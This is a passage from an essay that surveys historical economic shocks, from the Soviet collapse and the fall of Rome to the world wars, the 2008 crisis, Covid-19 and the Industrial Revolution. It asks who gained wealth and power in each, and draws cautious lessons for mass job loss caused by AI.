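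The collapse therefore brought turnover among the rich, but the newcomers still needed political protection. Braguinsky finds that the great majority of them developed a special relationship with the government, as insiders had always done. That made them vulnerable when the government changed. Of the seven or eight groups that dominated business under President Boris Yeltsin, the 1998 financial crisis destroyed two, the leaders of two more went into exile, and the leader of another, Khodorkovsky, went to prison.

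Government changed hands much less. *Long Soviet shadows* (Snegovaya and Petrov, 2022) found that about 60% of Vladimir Putin's elite had ties to the nomenklatura, mostly to its middle and lower ranks. According to The Insider's *They are from the Soviet Union*, the study covered the top 100 people by official position and by experts' views of their influence, and counted a tie if someone had been rising through the nomenklatura when the Soviet Union fell or had a parent in it. The results for 2010 and 2020 were similar.

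Such ties were 20 to 60 times as common among the top 100 as in the Soviet population. This comparison exaggerates the continuity, since almost anyone who had managed anything in the Soviet Union belonged to the nomenklatura. Other ex-communist countries are a fairer benchmark. In 1993, former Communist Party members made up 80–90% of Russia's political elite, compared with 47% of Lithuania's, 44% of Estonia's and 30% of Poland's (Snegovaya 2023, *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began*).

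The investigative outlet Proekt traced 58% of Russia's top officials to nomenklatura families. In *The Truth About Kremlin Elite Nepotism Isn't So Simple*, the columnist Sergei Shelin (2025) objects to calling these officials a hereditary aristocracy, replying that most were the children of factory directors, district officials and mid-level security officers. Putin's administration has almost no grandchildren of the men who ran the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Families can also lose everything when Putin tires of them. After the defence minister Sergei Shoigu lost his post, several generals around him went to prison.

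Shelin is right that this isn't simple inheritance of rule, which fits Snegovaya and Petrov's finding about the middle and lower ranks. People just below the top were best placed to gain from the collapse. They controlled the factories, files and contacts day to day, but the public didn't blame them for the old regime's failures. They also had reason to want change, because leaders usually stayed in office until they died, and the average member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was 68 in 1986. In a large company that AI disrupted, the equivalents might be the managers who control its data, contracts and computer systems, rather than the chief executive or junior staff.

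Political power did spread in the 1990s, mainly because the central government couldn't afford to keep it. Moscow struggled to pay its soldiers and officials, and between 1994 and 1998 it signed power-sharing agreements with 46 regions. When oil prices rose in the 2000s, Putin could pay for a stronger state and brought the regions, big business and the media back under control. Many of the new owners had little interest in stopping him, having profited from what the political scientist Joel Hellman called partial reform.

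### East Germany's cushioned collapse

Many Russians kept their jobs in the 1990s while their pay arrived late or lost its value, but many people in East Germany lost theirs. When the country joined West Germany in 1990, its firms were about a third as productive as their new competitors, and the Treuhand, the government agency in charge of them, closed many and sold the rest. The share of working-age people in the East with a job fell from 83% in 1990 to 65.2% in 1999, according to studies that London (2026) collects in *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks*.

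West Germany paid for much of the damage, sending more than €1.2 trillion east by 2004, or about €75,000 for each of the roughly 16 million people who had lived there in 1990. About half went to social support such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Median disposable income in the East settled at about 85% of the western level, and death rates fell steeply. In Russia, by contrast, life expectancy dropped sharply between 1989 and 1994.

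After reunification, West Germans took most of the leading posts in eastern Germany. Michael Bluhm and Olaf Jacobs (2016) found that East Germans held only 23% of top positions there, although they made up 87% of the population. Across the whole country, they held 1.7% of such positions and made up 17% of the population. West Germans also bought most of the companies that the Treuhand sold. Elite turnover was far more thorough than in Russia because West Germany could supply judges, managers and professors to replace the old ones.

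East Germans gained free elections, independent courts and the right to move freely. This is a rare case in which a collapse quickly dispersed political power and the change lasted. It happened because West Germany, a rich democracy, took over the East, and no one could do that for a whole world economy disrupted by AI.

Money didn't prevent lasting political damage either. East Germans who had lost their jobs trusted others less and took less interest in politics up to 30 years later. London concludes that a basic income might not prevent unrest after AI job losses. The comparison is imperfect because East Germans also had to adapt to a new currency, new laws and new bosses, which could have contributed to these effects.

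### Who gained when Rome fell

The western Roman Empire broke up during the 5th century, and no richer neighbour rescued it. Its richest families had owned land in several provinces, and the historian Olympiodorus wrote that some received 4,000 pounds of gold a year. Scheidel cites these families as a case of levelling through state collapse, since they lost their profitable offices and the army that protected their distant estates. The Vandals, for example, had conquered the richest part of North Africa by 439. By the late 6th century, Pope Gregory I was giving impoverished nobles small gifts of money and wine. Scheidel also cites remains which show that houses in Britain became smaller and more equal in size after Roman rule ended.

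Some of the old Roman elite adapted. In Gaul, now mostly France, senatorial families moved into the Church, and Bishop Gregory of Tours claimed that all but five of the previous bishops of Tours were his relatives. Elsewhere, Germanic kings and their followers became the new landlords.

Peasants may have gained some independence after the western Roman Empire collapsed. The historian Chris Wickham (2005) argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* that landlords in much of western Europe were poorer between about 500 and 800 than they had been under Rome, and controlled fewer peasants. Kings also gradually stopped collecting the heavy Roman land tax. Lords regained control over peasants in the following centuries, but power still stayed dispersed for longer than it has after most revolutions.

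### Luke Kemp on the benefits of collapse

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues more broadly in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that a state's collapse can leave ordinary people better off, because nobody is left to tax them, conscript them or force them to work. The book draws on data about hundreds of fallen states and empires. Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a society that a few people run by dominating the rest. Goliaths grow where rulers can seize stored food such as grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. Kemp argues that their elites take more and more until the state becomes fragile.

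Skeletons provide some of the best evidence of how people fared when older empires collapsed. Adult height partly reflects childhood diet and illness. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) compiled the heights of nearly 9,500 Europeans from the past two millennia. Average height stagnated under the Roman Empire and rose in the 5th and 6th centuries, as the western empire collapsed.

Taller skeletons don't prove that losing the state made people healthier. The population had also fallen, which left more land and cattle for each survivor, much as happened after the Black Death. Fewer people lived in crowded cities, where disease spread easily, and migrants from the north may have been taller to begin with. Signs of disease on bones are even harder to interpret because they take time to form. A person who died quickly of an infection can leave a healthier-looking skeleton than one who survived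 it for years.

Other remains suggest that ordinary people became poorer. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins had been common even in modest Roman households. They became rare in much of the West and nearly vanished in Britain. Both findings could be true, since a farmer who paid less tax could eat better while owning fewer manufactured goods.

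*The Irish Times* called Kemp's book "powerful if uneven", and its reviewer, Andrew Lynch, placed it among books that offer one great unifying theory. A theory that covers hundreds of collapses has to treat very different events as the same kind of event. Researchers who measure the health of later generations can also easily overlook the people who died in a collapse.

### Who could live without the state

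People who could feed and protect themselves survived a collapse much more easily. Roman peasants already grew their own food, so they could gain when the tax collector stopped coming. But the city of Rome relied on grain that the state shipped in, much of it from North Africa. Its population fell from at least half a million around 400 to well under 100,000 by the middle of the 6th century, as people left or died.

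Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the war and famine that followed killed at least 200,000 people. But Peter Leeson (2007) compared the last years of the dictatorship with the early 2000s and found that most of his 18 measures of living standards had improved. Many Somalis lived by herding, and clan elders settled disputes under customary law. Foreign aid and money from relatives abroad also helped.

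In the 1990s Russians could meet only half of this condition. They grew most of their potatoes on family plots, which helped prevent hunger, but they couldn't protect their savings or shares. Vadim Volkov's *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002) describes how businesses paid gangs and private security firms for protection the police and courts failed to provide. East Germans didn't have to feed or protect themselves, because a working state took over both jobs.

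Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be much worse for ordinary people than most earlier ones. He told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that leaders fighting to keep power would now have nuclear weapons, and that threats such as climate change are more severe than those earlier societies faced. Most people also have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure, so they couldn't easily return to farming.

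Mass job loss to AI wouldn't necessarily bring down the state. As long as courts and police kept working, owners would keep the protection that Roman senators lost. If the state did fail, displaced workers would be in a worse position than Roman peasants were. Perhaps four-fifths of people in the Roman world worked on the land, compared with fewer than 2% of American workers today.

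## Who gained from the world wars, the Depression, the 2008 crisis and Covid-19?

Most governments in rich countries survived the large shocks of the past century, and many came out stronger. They could decide whom to tax, whom to rescue and whether workers could organise, so similar shocks had very different results. During the world wars, economic inequality fell more than at any other time in modern records. The Depression strengthened American unions but helped bring a dictatorship to power in Germany, and the 2008 crisis led to a record rise in American wealth inequality.

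### The levelling of 1914–1945

In the Western countries studied in *Wealth and History* (Waldenström, 2021), the richest 1%'s share of private wealth fell from 50–70% around 1910 to 20–30% by the 1970s. Top incomes fell faster than top fortunes, especially during the Second World War. In France, the top 1%'s share of income nearly halved (Brassac, 2026). The table compares Japanese figures from *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005* (Moriguchi and Saez, 2010) with an American series from *Pareto's Limits* (2024).

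| Share of all income | Japan, 1938 | Japan, 1945 | United States, 1940 | United States, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 20% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Richest 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Richest 0.01% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

In both countries, the very richest lost the largest fraction of their share. The war had little effect on the share of the 4% of Japanese just below the top 1%. The difference was mostly due to income from property. Before the war, about half of the top 1%'s income in Japan came from rents, interest and dividends. By 1947, almost all of it came from businesses they ran.

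Vincent Geloso and colleagues (2022) argue that flaws in the tax data make pre-war inequality in the United States look higher than it was. If they are right, inequality fell less than the figures show.

### Destruction, inflation, controls and taxes

Destroying capital doesn't reduce inequality if everyone loses the same proportion. If one family owns 1,000 units and another owns 10, the first still owns a hundred times as much after both lose half. The economic historian Jean-Laurent Rosenthal says in Caltech's *Two Hundred Years of Wealth and Inequality in Paris* that the First World War caused the largest losses of any shock he studied but had no effect on the distribution of wealth in Paris because it hit everybody. He thinks the Depression and the Second World War did reduce inequality. But Brassac reports that wealth inequality in Paris barely changed between 1937 and 1947, while the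 total wealth of French households collapsed relative to national income.

Japan's records make it easier to separate the causes, because strict controls came several years before the worst inflation. From 1938 the military government tried to direct money and food towards the war. Dividends had normally exceeded 10% of a company's equity, but the government limited them to 8% in 1940 and 5% by 1945. It also regulated rents, capped executives' bonuses, and from 1941 used a rice price system that favoured tenant farmers over landlords. Moriguchi and Saez find that each type of top income fell at about the time the government restricted it.

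Consumer prices in Japan rose by 5,300% between 1944 and 1948. A bond's annual payment of 1,000 yen bought only as much in 1948 as 19 yen had in 1944. Inflation, bombing and post-war reforms together reduced the average size of the very largest estates by a factor of 140 between 1936 and 1949.

The military government made incomes more equal while concentrating power, much as in outcome C in the village. The rich lost much of their income, while workers lost much of their say because independent unions were abolished.

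France's National Solidarity Levy of 1945 taxed the largest fortunes at up to 20% and wartime gains at up to 100%. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment*, finds that taxing war profiteers proved much harder than the public had hoped. Inflation eroded fortunes without any need for tax inspectors, but it also wiped out the savings of people who had never been rich. Rent controls, nationalisation and the loss of foreign assets fell more heavily on the wealthy.

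Regular taxes mattered more in the following decades, because they slowed the rebuilding of fortunes. *The End of the Rentiers* (Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, 2017) concludes from estimates based on individual inheritance records in Paris that wealth would have returned more easily to its pre-1914 distribution if the city had suffered the shocks without the new taxes on income and inheritance. *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (Piketty and Saez, 2003) suggests the same explanation for America.

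Wages became more equal too. Piketty and Saez find that the share of American wages going to the highest earners was flat before the Second World War and fell steeply during it. Unemployment dropped from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, so employers had to compete for workers. From 1942 employers also needed a federal board's permission for most pay rises, and the board approved increases more readily for low-paid workers. The gap between high and low wages didn't widen again for decades.

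Waldenström disputes the view that wars and taxes were the main cause of the long fall in wealth inequality. He notes that top wealth shares followed a similar path in countries that stayed out of the wars, such as Sweden. In his account, ordinary people gained most by buying homes and building up pensions, which now make up about three-quarters of private wealth in the countries he studied. He credits better schooling and labour rights for much of this gain.

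His objection is stronger for wealth than for income. Slow growth in home ownership can't explain why the top 1% of Japanese lost two-thirds of their income share in seven years, but it could well explain why wealth was still spreading 30 years later. Sweden also had strong unions and high taxes, so its experience doesn't show that wealth would have spread without them.

### How conscription helped to justify taxing the rich

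Before 1914, even democracies taxed the rich lightly. The top American income tax rate then rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and Britain's rose from about 8% before the war to 60% in 1920.

In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) attribute much of this increase to mass armies. Supporters of progressive taxes had long argued that the rich could more easily spare the money. Conscription gave them a stronger argument, that heavy taxes on the rich would make the sacrifice of war more equal. The government was forcing millions of men, most of whom owned little, to risk their lives, while many owners stayed at home and profited from war contracts.

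The two political scientists later studied two centuries of tax data from 20 countries, according to Michigan Radio (2015). Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than those that didn't. According to EuropeNow's review of their 2016 book, *Taxing the Rich*, they found little evidence that democratisation or growing inequality led to high taxes on the rich. If so, AI job losses alone may not lead voters to tax the winners.

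A simpler explanation is that governments at war needed money and the rich had it. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, Scheve and Stasavage reply that politics mattered more than the need for revenue. But the two are hard to separate because the countries with the largest armies also had the highest war costs. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) objects that comparing national tax rates can't isolate the mechanism.

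*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) uses data from up to 18 countries and finds that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich had a strong reason to resist, since they already expected the war to destroy some of their wealth. On this view, conscripts' sacrifice gave them a case for taxing the rich, but they were more likely to succeed where the rich were already weak. An AI boom would probably give the owners of AI companies more money to fight such taxes.

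The wartime argument weakened as memories of the wars faded. According to a summary of the book by Canadians for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, modern military technology requires fewer soldiers, so governments no longer ask most families for a sacrifice that would need repaying.

### New owners in occupied Japan

The American-led occupation of Japan, from 1945 to 1952, didn't reduce the top 1%'s share of income any further. But it changed who owned land and companies, and Moriguchi and Saez think this prevented incomes from becoming concentrated again.

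Under the land reform of 1947–50, the government bought nearly 2 million hectares from landlords and sold the land to tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to 10%. The government based its prices on values from before the worst inflation, so tenants paid very little in real terms. Landlords received bonds that soon lost most of their value.

The occupiers also dissolved the family holding companies that controlled the *zaibatsu*, sold their shares to a wide range of buyers and removed many senior executives. At 20 leading manufacturers, the ten largest shareholders held 23% of the board seats in 1935 and none after 1947. Salaried managers took over, and they earned far less than their predecessors. At five leading electric power companies, the executive bonus fell from 28 times the average Japanese income in 1936 to 1.5 times in 1955.

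The companies fared better than the families. The occupiers listed 325 firms for possible break-up but split fewer than 20, partly because the United States increasingly wanted a strong ally against communism. In the 1950s many former Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo companies regrouped around their banks. As in Russia after 1991, people just below the top were well placed to move up, but Japan's new managers gained control of companies without becoming tycoons.

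Japan also dispersed political power. Women voted in a national election for the first time in 1946, a new constitution strengthened parliament, and about half of all employees belonged to unions by 1949. The occupiers set limits, banning a general strike in 1947. But like East Germans after 1990, the Japanese gained lasting rights under an outside power that could overrule the old elite. These changes didn't stop average real incomes from rising sixfold between 1955 and 1973.

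### American unions in the Depression

About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, so employers could easily replace anyone who complained. Yet union membership rose from about 3 million that year to about 14 million in 1945, partly because of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which included public jobs, pensions, unemployment insurance and a minimum wage. It also included the Wagner Act of 1935, which banned employers from firing people for joining a union and required them to bargain with any union that most of their workers supported.

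Workers also found a way to strike when jobs were scarce. Starting at the end of 1936, General Motors employees in Flint, Michigan, occupied several factories for 44 days. The company couldn't bring in replacements because the strikers were sitting beside the machines. Michigan's governor sent troops to keep order but refused to use them to evict the strikers, and General Motors agreed to recognise the union. The strike's success depended on both the occupation and an elected governor who wouldn't use force to end it.

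The New Deal gave millions of people more say at work, but the Wagner Act and the original pension system excluded farm and domestic workers, who made up most of the Black workforce in the South.

Inequality also took a long time to fall. The richest tenth of Americans still received about 44% of income in 1940, according to the series in *Pareto's Limits*, and 32% in 1944. Henry Farber and colleagues (2021) used old opinion surveys to identify union households and concluded that unions explain a significant part of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. The most plausible account is that unions grew during the Depression and became much more effective once the war made workers scarce. If AI kept workers plentiful, unions might win legal rights but not much higher pay.

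### Germany and the firms connected to the Nazis

Germany had about 6 million registered unemployed at the start of 1933. Its government had responded to the Depression by cutting spending and raising taxes. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) found that it rose more in places where these measures were harsher.

Gary King and colleagues (2008) found that the Nazis did especially well among people who had become poorer but were unlikely to be laid off, such as self-employed shopkeepers. People who had lost their jobs tended to turn to the Communists and weren't the Nazis' main source of new voters. This casts doubt on the assumption that job losses will unite the people they hurt behind redistribution, since people frightened by a crisis may want very different things from those who have lost their jobs.

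Investors quickly saw which firms might benefit from the new Nazi government. Ferguson and Voth (2008), in *Betting on Hitler*, collected monthly prices for 789 securities on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a firm as connected if its managers or supervisory board included someone who had given the Nazis money or important political support. About one firm in seven qualified, and because most of these were large, they made up more than half of the market by value.

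Between November 1932 and January 1933, connected firms' shares showed no statistically significant advantage over other firms' shares. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January. Between 10 January and 10 March, connected firms' shares rose about 7% on average, while the others' hardly rose. Ferguson and Voth put the gap at 5% to 8%, depending on which other differences between firms they controlled for. Most of the gap appeared after 10 February, as the government suppressed the Communists and won a parliamentary majority with its allies.

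On 20 February, Hitler had told a group of businessmen that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Hermann Göring said the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and those present set up a campaign fund of 3 million Reichsmarks. On 2 May the government dissolved the unions.

The share prices show that investors expected a dictatorship to favour its supporters. They don't show that big business put Hitler in power, and the historian Henry Turner argued that few large companies had given the party much money before 1933. Investors as a whole don't seem to have been especially enthusiastic either, since the German market rose about as much as the British and French ones in the first half of 1933. Over the following years, the regime forced Jewish owners out of business and transferred their companies to others. Well-connected elites gained, while workers lost their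 unions and everyone lost the vote. Charlotte Bartels (2019) finds that the top 1%'s share of German income rose sharply before the war.

### How people vote after financial crises

Germany was an extreme case of a common pattern. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870 in *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015). On average, the far right's vote rose by about 30% in the five years after a financial crisis, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to about 13%. The far left gained much less. Parliaments became more divided and governments had smaller majorities, which made it harder to agree on reforms. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

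The far right made no comparable gains after ordinary recessions or severe economic shocks that didn't involve a financial crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters blame financial crises on bankers and politicians, and resent paying to rescue the people responsible. AI job losses might therefore affect elections less than a financial crisis would, unless voters blamed AI companies in the same way or a fall in AI shares caused a financial crisis.

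An angry vote can remove a government, but it gives voters lasting influence only if the new government protects the courts, unions and elections through which people can oppose it.

### Homeowners, shareholders and banks after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis began in the American mortgage market. Using household surveys covering seven decades, Kuhn, Schularick and Steins (2019) found in *Income and Wealth Inequality in America, 1949-2016* that the crisis's effect on people's wealth depended on what they owned. The richest tenth of Americans consistently held more than 90% of shares, while everyone else held about half of all housing wealth, often with large mortgages.

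A household's gain or loss from price changes can be written as:

q = Σ αⱼ·Δpⱼ

Here q is the percentage change in the household's wealth, αⱼ is the value of asset j as a fraction of that wealth, and Δpⱼ is the percentage change in the asset's price. Borrowing can push α far above 1. Suppose a family has a $200,000 house, a $150,000 mortgage and nothing else. Its wealth is $50,000, so α for the house is 4. A richer family owns a $1 million house outright and $4 million in shares.

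In 2016 American house prices were still about 10% below their 2007 peak, while shares were about 30% above their 2007 level after inflation. At those prices, the first family loses $20,000, or 40% of its wealth. The second loses $100,000 on its house but gains $1.2 million on its shares, so its wealth rises by 22%. The first family could lose everything if a job loss forced it to sell at the bottom of the market.

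Kuhn and colleagues estimate that price changes alone cost the poorer half of households about 15% of their 2007 wealth by 2016. These households' total losses were much larger. Their real wealth doubled between 1971 and 2007, but by 2013 it had fallen to 20% below its 1971 level. The richest tenth's share of wealth rose by almost 6 percentage points between 2007 and 2016, the largest spike in wealth inequality since the Second World War. Income inequality changed only modestly, so income data alone would miss most of these changes.

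The rescue helped shareholders more than homeowners. Congress authorised $700 billion to stabilise the financial system, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and bought bonds on a huge scale, which tends to raise the price of other assets. The government's main programme for permanently reducing mortgage payments helped fewer than 2 million households, although officials had promised to help 3 to 4 million. Families who lost their homes also missed the later recovery in house prices.

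Still, the rescue did not cause the whole rise in inequality. Without it, more banks would probably have failed and unemployment would have risen further, which would have hurt people with few savings most. A government could have protected the banks and also written off more mortgage debt or taken a larger share of the banks' later profits.

In the 2008 crisis, shareholders of some incumbents, including Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, lost nearly everything. But the strongest banks bought weak ones, often with official encouragement. JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual and the investment bank Bear Stearns, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia. Between 2007 and 2017, these three buyers' share of American deposits rose from about a fifth to almost a third, while the number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from about 8,500 to 5,700.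 New rules made large banks safer by requiring them to hold more capital, but the banks remained larger than before the crisis.

Anger at the rescue had some effect on taxes. Julian Limberg (2019) finds that countries hit by the crisis tended to raise their top income tax rates afterwards, and attributes this to the kind of compensation argument that Scheve and Stasavage describe. The increases were tiny compared with those of the world wars.

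### Owners and low-paid workers after Covid-19

The pandemic is the main recent evidence for the idea that a sudden shock makes governments generous. The American government sent most households three payments in 2020 and 2021 and greatly increased unemployment benefits, but the people who received this help gained no lasting power to keep it. A temporary benefit for parents helped reduce child poverty to 5.2% in 2021, on a measure that counts government aid. Congress let the benefit expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

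Owners also received a lot of public money. The government lent about $800 billion to small businesses to keep staff on the payroll and later forgave most of the loans. David Autor and nine other economists (2022) estimated that only 23–34% of this money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders, and about three-quarters of the total benefited the richest fifth of households.

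American shares fell by a third in five weeks in early 2020, then returned to their old peak by August after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and promised to buy corporate bonds. Americans for Tax Fairness and the Institute for Policy Studies, two groups that campaign against inequality, calculated from *Forbes* data that American billionaires' wealth rose by 70% between March 2020 and October 2021, from about $2.9 trillion to $5 trillion. Starting the count near the bottom of the market exaggerates the gain, but by October 2021 shares were well above their pre-pandemic peak.

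House prices also rose during the pandemic. The median American family's wealth grew by 37% after inflation between 2019 and 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's survey. Owners with mortgages gained for the same reason they had lost so heavily after 2008, while tenants faced higher rents and a more expensive first home.

Low-paid workers gained through higher wages. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) found that low wages in the United States rose so quickly after the first phase of the pandemic that they reversed about a third of the previous four decades' increase in the 90/10 ratio. This measure of inequality divides the wage that 10% of workers exceed by the wage that 90% exceed.

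Autor and colleagues attribute the change to a tight labour market. By March 2022 there were about two job openings for every unemployed American, so someone in a badly paid restaurant job could easily find a better one. The economists found that young workers without a degree became more responsive to pay differences between employers when deciding whether to leave, and that most of the wage gains went to people who changed employers. Firms that had relied on staff having nowhere better to go had to raise pay, as English landlords did after the Black Death.

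Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* followed wages up to November 2025 and found that the lowest-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains. Adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and gender made the wage compression look slightly stronger. But real wages for the lowest-paid hardly grew in 2025, and Dube warns that their gains are the most vulnerable if unemployment rises and hiring slows.

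Low-paid workers gained no new institution to defend their higher wages. Union membership fell from 10.8% of American employees in 2020 to 9.9% in 2024. By contrast, Americans who benefited from wartime labour shortages in the 1940s already had large unions protected by law, which helped them keep their gains when the shortages ended.

Covid-19 showed that support for asset prices can help owners within months, while workers have to wait until employers need them again. Central banks would probably respond to large AI job losses by cutting interest rates, which would tend to raise share prices even if hiring didn't recover. Low-paid workers gained after 2020 because most of the lost jobs came back and employers couldn't fill them. If AI did those jobs instead, workers would have to rely much more on taxes and organising to get a share of the gains.

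## Who gained when earlier technologies replaced workers?

A machine that takes over a trade can permanently end demand for that trade's workers, unlike a pandemic. Britain's Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, is the example economists most often compare with AI. It eventually made most people far richer, but living standards rose slowly for decades, and landowners remained the dominant class for about a century. Most of the workers who lost their trades died before workers like them gained the vote.

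### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers, and the economic historian Robert Allen later named the period after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% by the middle of the 19th, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

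Allen explains both phases with one model. New technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners invested part of those profits, but for decades the country had less capital than the new technology could use, and wages stagnated. By about 1850 investment had caught up, and wages began to grow with output. In the land-and-labour example, machine workers stopped depressing wages once capital had doubled. On Allen's account, Britain took about two generations to reach the equivalent point.

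Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the fall in the labour share. The disagreement is mostly about prices. The labour share is:

LS = wL / pY

The labour share is wL/pY, where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of what the economy produces and Y its real output. Workers judge their wages by the price of food and rent, but the labour share depends on p, which includes the price of exports such as cotton cloth, and cloth was getting much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27% relative to the cost of living, but by 40% relative to the price of British output. Output per worker rose by 44%. A labour share of 61% in 1770 therefore becomes 61 × 1.40/1.44, or about 59%, in 1840. Allen didn't have the price data to do this calculation in 2009.

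| Share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (Allen) | 57% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Labour (Crafts) | 61% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Profits (Allen) | 22% | 26% | 35% | 47% |
| Profits (Crafts) | 17% | 26% | 24% | 31% |
| Land rents (both) | 22% | 18% | 15% | 9% |

Crafts probably has the better case on the labour share. Allen himself later estimated, from tables of what each social class earned, that it was 57% in both 1798 and 1846. Living standards are less settled, with estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 ranging from 12% to 47%.

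In Crafts's figures, profits grew mainly at the expense of land rents, so money moved from the old rich to the new rich. He also warns economists to look elsewhere for a precedent for AI, because the technology of the Industrial Revolution spread so slowly. Steam power added about 0.02% a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution came after 1850, almost a century after James Watt's patent. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers in 1851.

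That makes the period weak evidence about a fast shock to the whole economy. But the labour share can stay stable while workers in a single trade are ruined, and Crafts himself calls the effect of machines on some workers devastating.

### The handloom weavers

Weavers gained from the first wave of cotton machinery. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who worked at home on handlooms. In the best years before 1800, they may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The trade was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up.

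Weavers' average pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while pay in cotton factories stayed at around 120. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–25.

Handloom weavers' pay started falling too early for power looms to be the cause. Muslin rates in Bolton had been dropping since 1800, and in 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers. The number of weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and competition among them must have held pay down. But power looms ended any chance of recovery. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms in 1833, and only 43,000 handloom weavers in 1850.

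The historian David Landes thought that many weavers stayed in their trade because they valued their independence more than a factory wage. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820, machines had already taken over spinning, and no other industry was booming. Weavers also couldn't legally bargain as a group, and Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808.

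The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably helped change his mind.

New kinds of work did appear. Crafts cites estimates that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. But a 50-year-old weaver who had always worked at home was unlikely to become a clerk.

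### How long landowners stayed on top

Landed aristocrats, not mill owners, were still the richest people in Britain in the early 19th century. The Duke of Sutherland, who died in 1833, left £1 million as well as 1.5 million acres, and was worth at least £7 million in total. The historian William Rubinstein listed 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving at least £100,000, not counting land. The London Review of Books' *Who Were the Rich?* reports that big industrial fortunes were very rare among them. Most of the new money came from trade, finance, the professions and luxury goods, and London accounted for two-thirds of the wealth.

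Rubinstein estimated that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880. Rents were shrinking as a share of the economy, but the economy was growing, and landowners could also own coal mines or urban property. In *Men of Property*, Rubinstein found that among the other Victorian rich, more fortunes came from commerce and finance than from manufacturing. Landowners also held a solid majority in the House of Commons in 1870 and dominated the cabinet, according to a London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*.

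Cannadine dates the landowners' decline from about 1880 and blames cheap American grain and meat, then heavy taxes. Records of wills suggest that many families kept their wealth for longer. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) finds no fall in the average wealth of hereditary peers during the farming depression of the late 19th century, and no serious decline until the Second World War. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, studied 250 lesser landowners in three counties and found that they kept their wealth by moving money from land into safer investments. Until 1926, however, the records left out property tied up in family settlements, much of it farmland, so they could understate the losses.

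Historians disagree about how far industrialists joined the landed elite. Brown, in *New men of wealth and the purchase of land in Great Britain*, counts 2,566 newly rich people who bought estates of more than 1,000 acres between 1780 and 1879. Nicholas (2003), in *Businessmen and land ownership in the late nineteenth century*, found that few of 295 businessmen owned land on a large scale. These findings can both be right, because Cannadine puts the landed class at only about 7,000 men in 1870, and 2,566 buyers could change a group that small substantially even if most businessmen never bought an estate. Others entered through marriage or a new title. The thesis *Social capital and elite persistence in late Victorian and Edwardian England* describes this as a controlled admission of new wealth.

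Industrialisation weakened inherited rank. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring and colleagues, 2025) compared individual wealth before and after the Industrial Revolution. Titles and surnames explained significantly less of who was rich afterwards, and the change was largest in the areas that industry had affected most. But *Intergenerational Mobility in England, 1858-2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2013) followed 21,618 people with rare surnames and still found a link between the wealth of relatives five generations apart. The elite did change, but slowly, and for a long time new families mostly joined the old ones.

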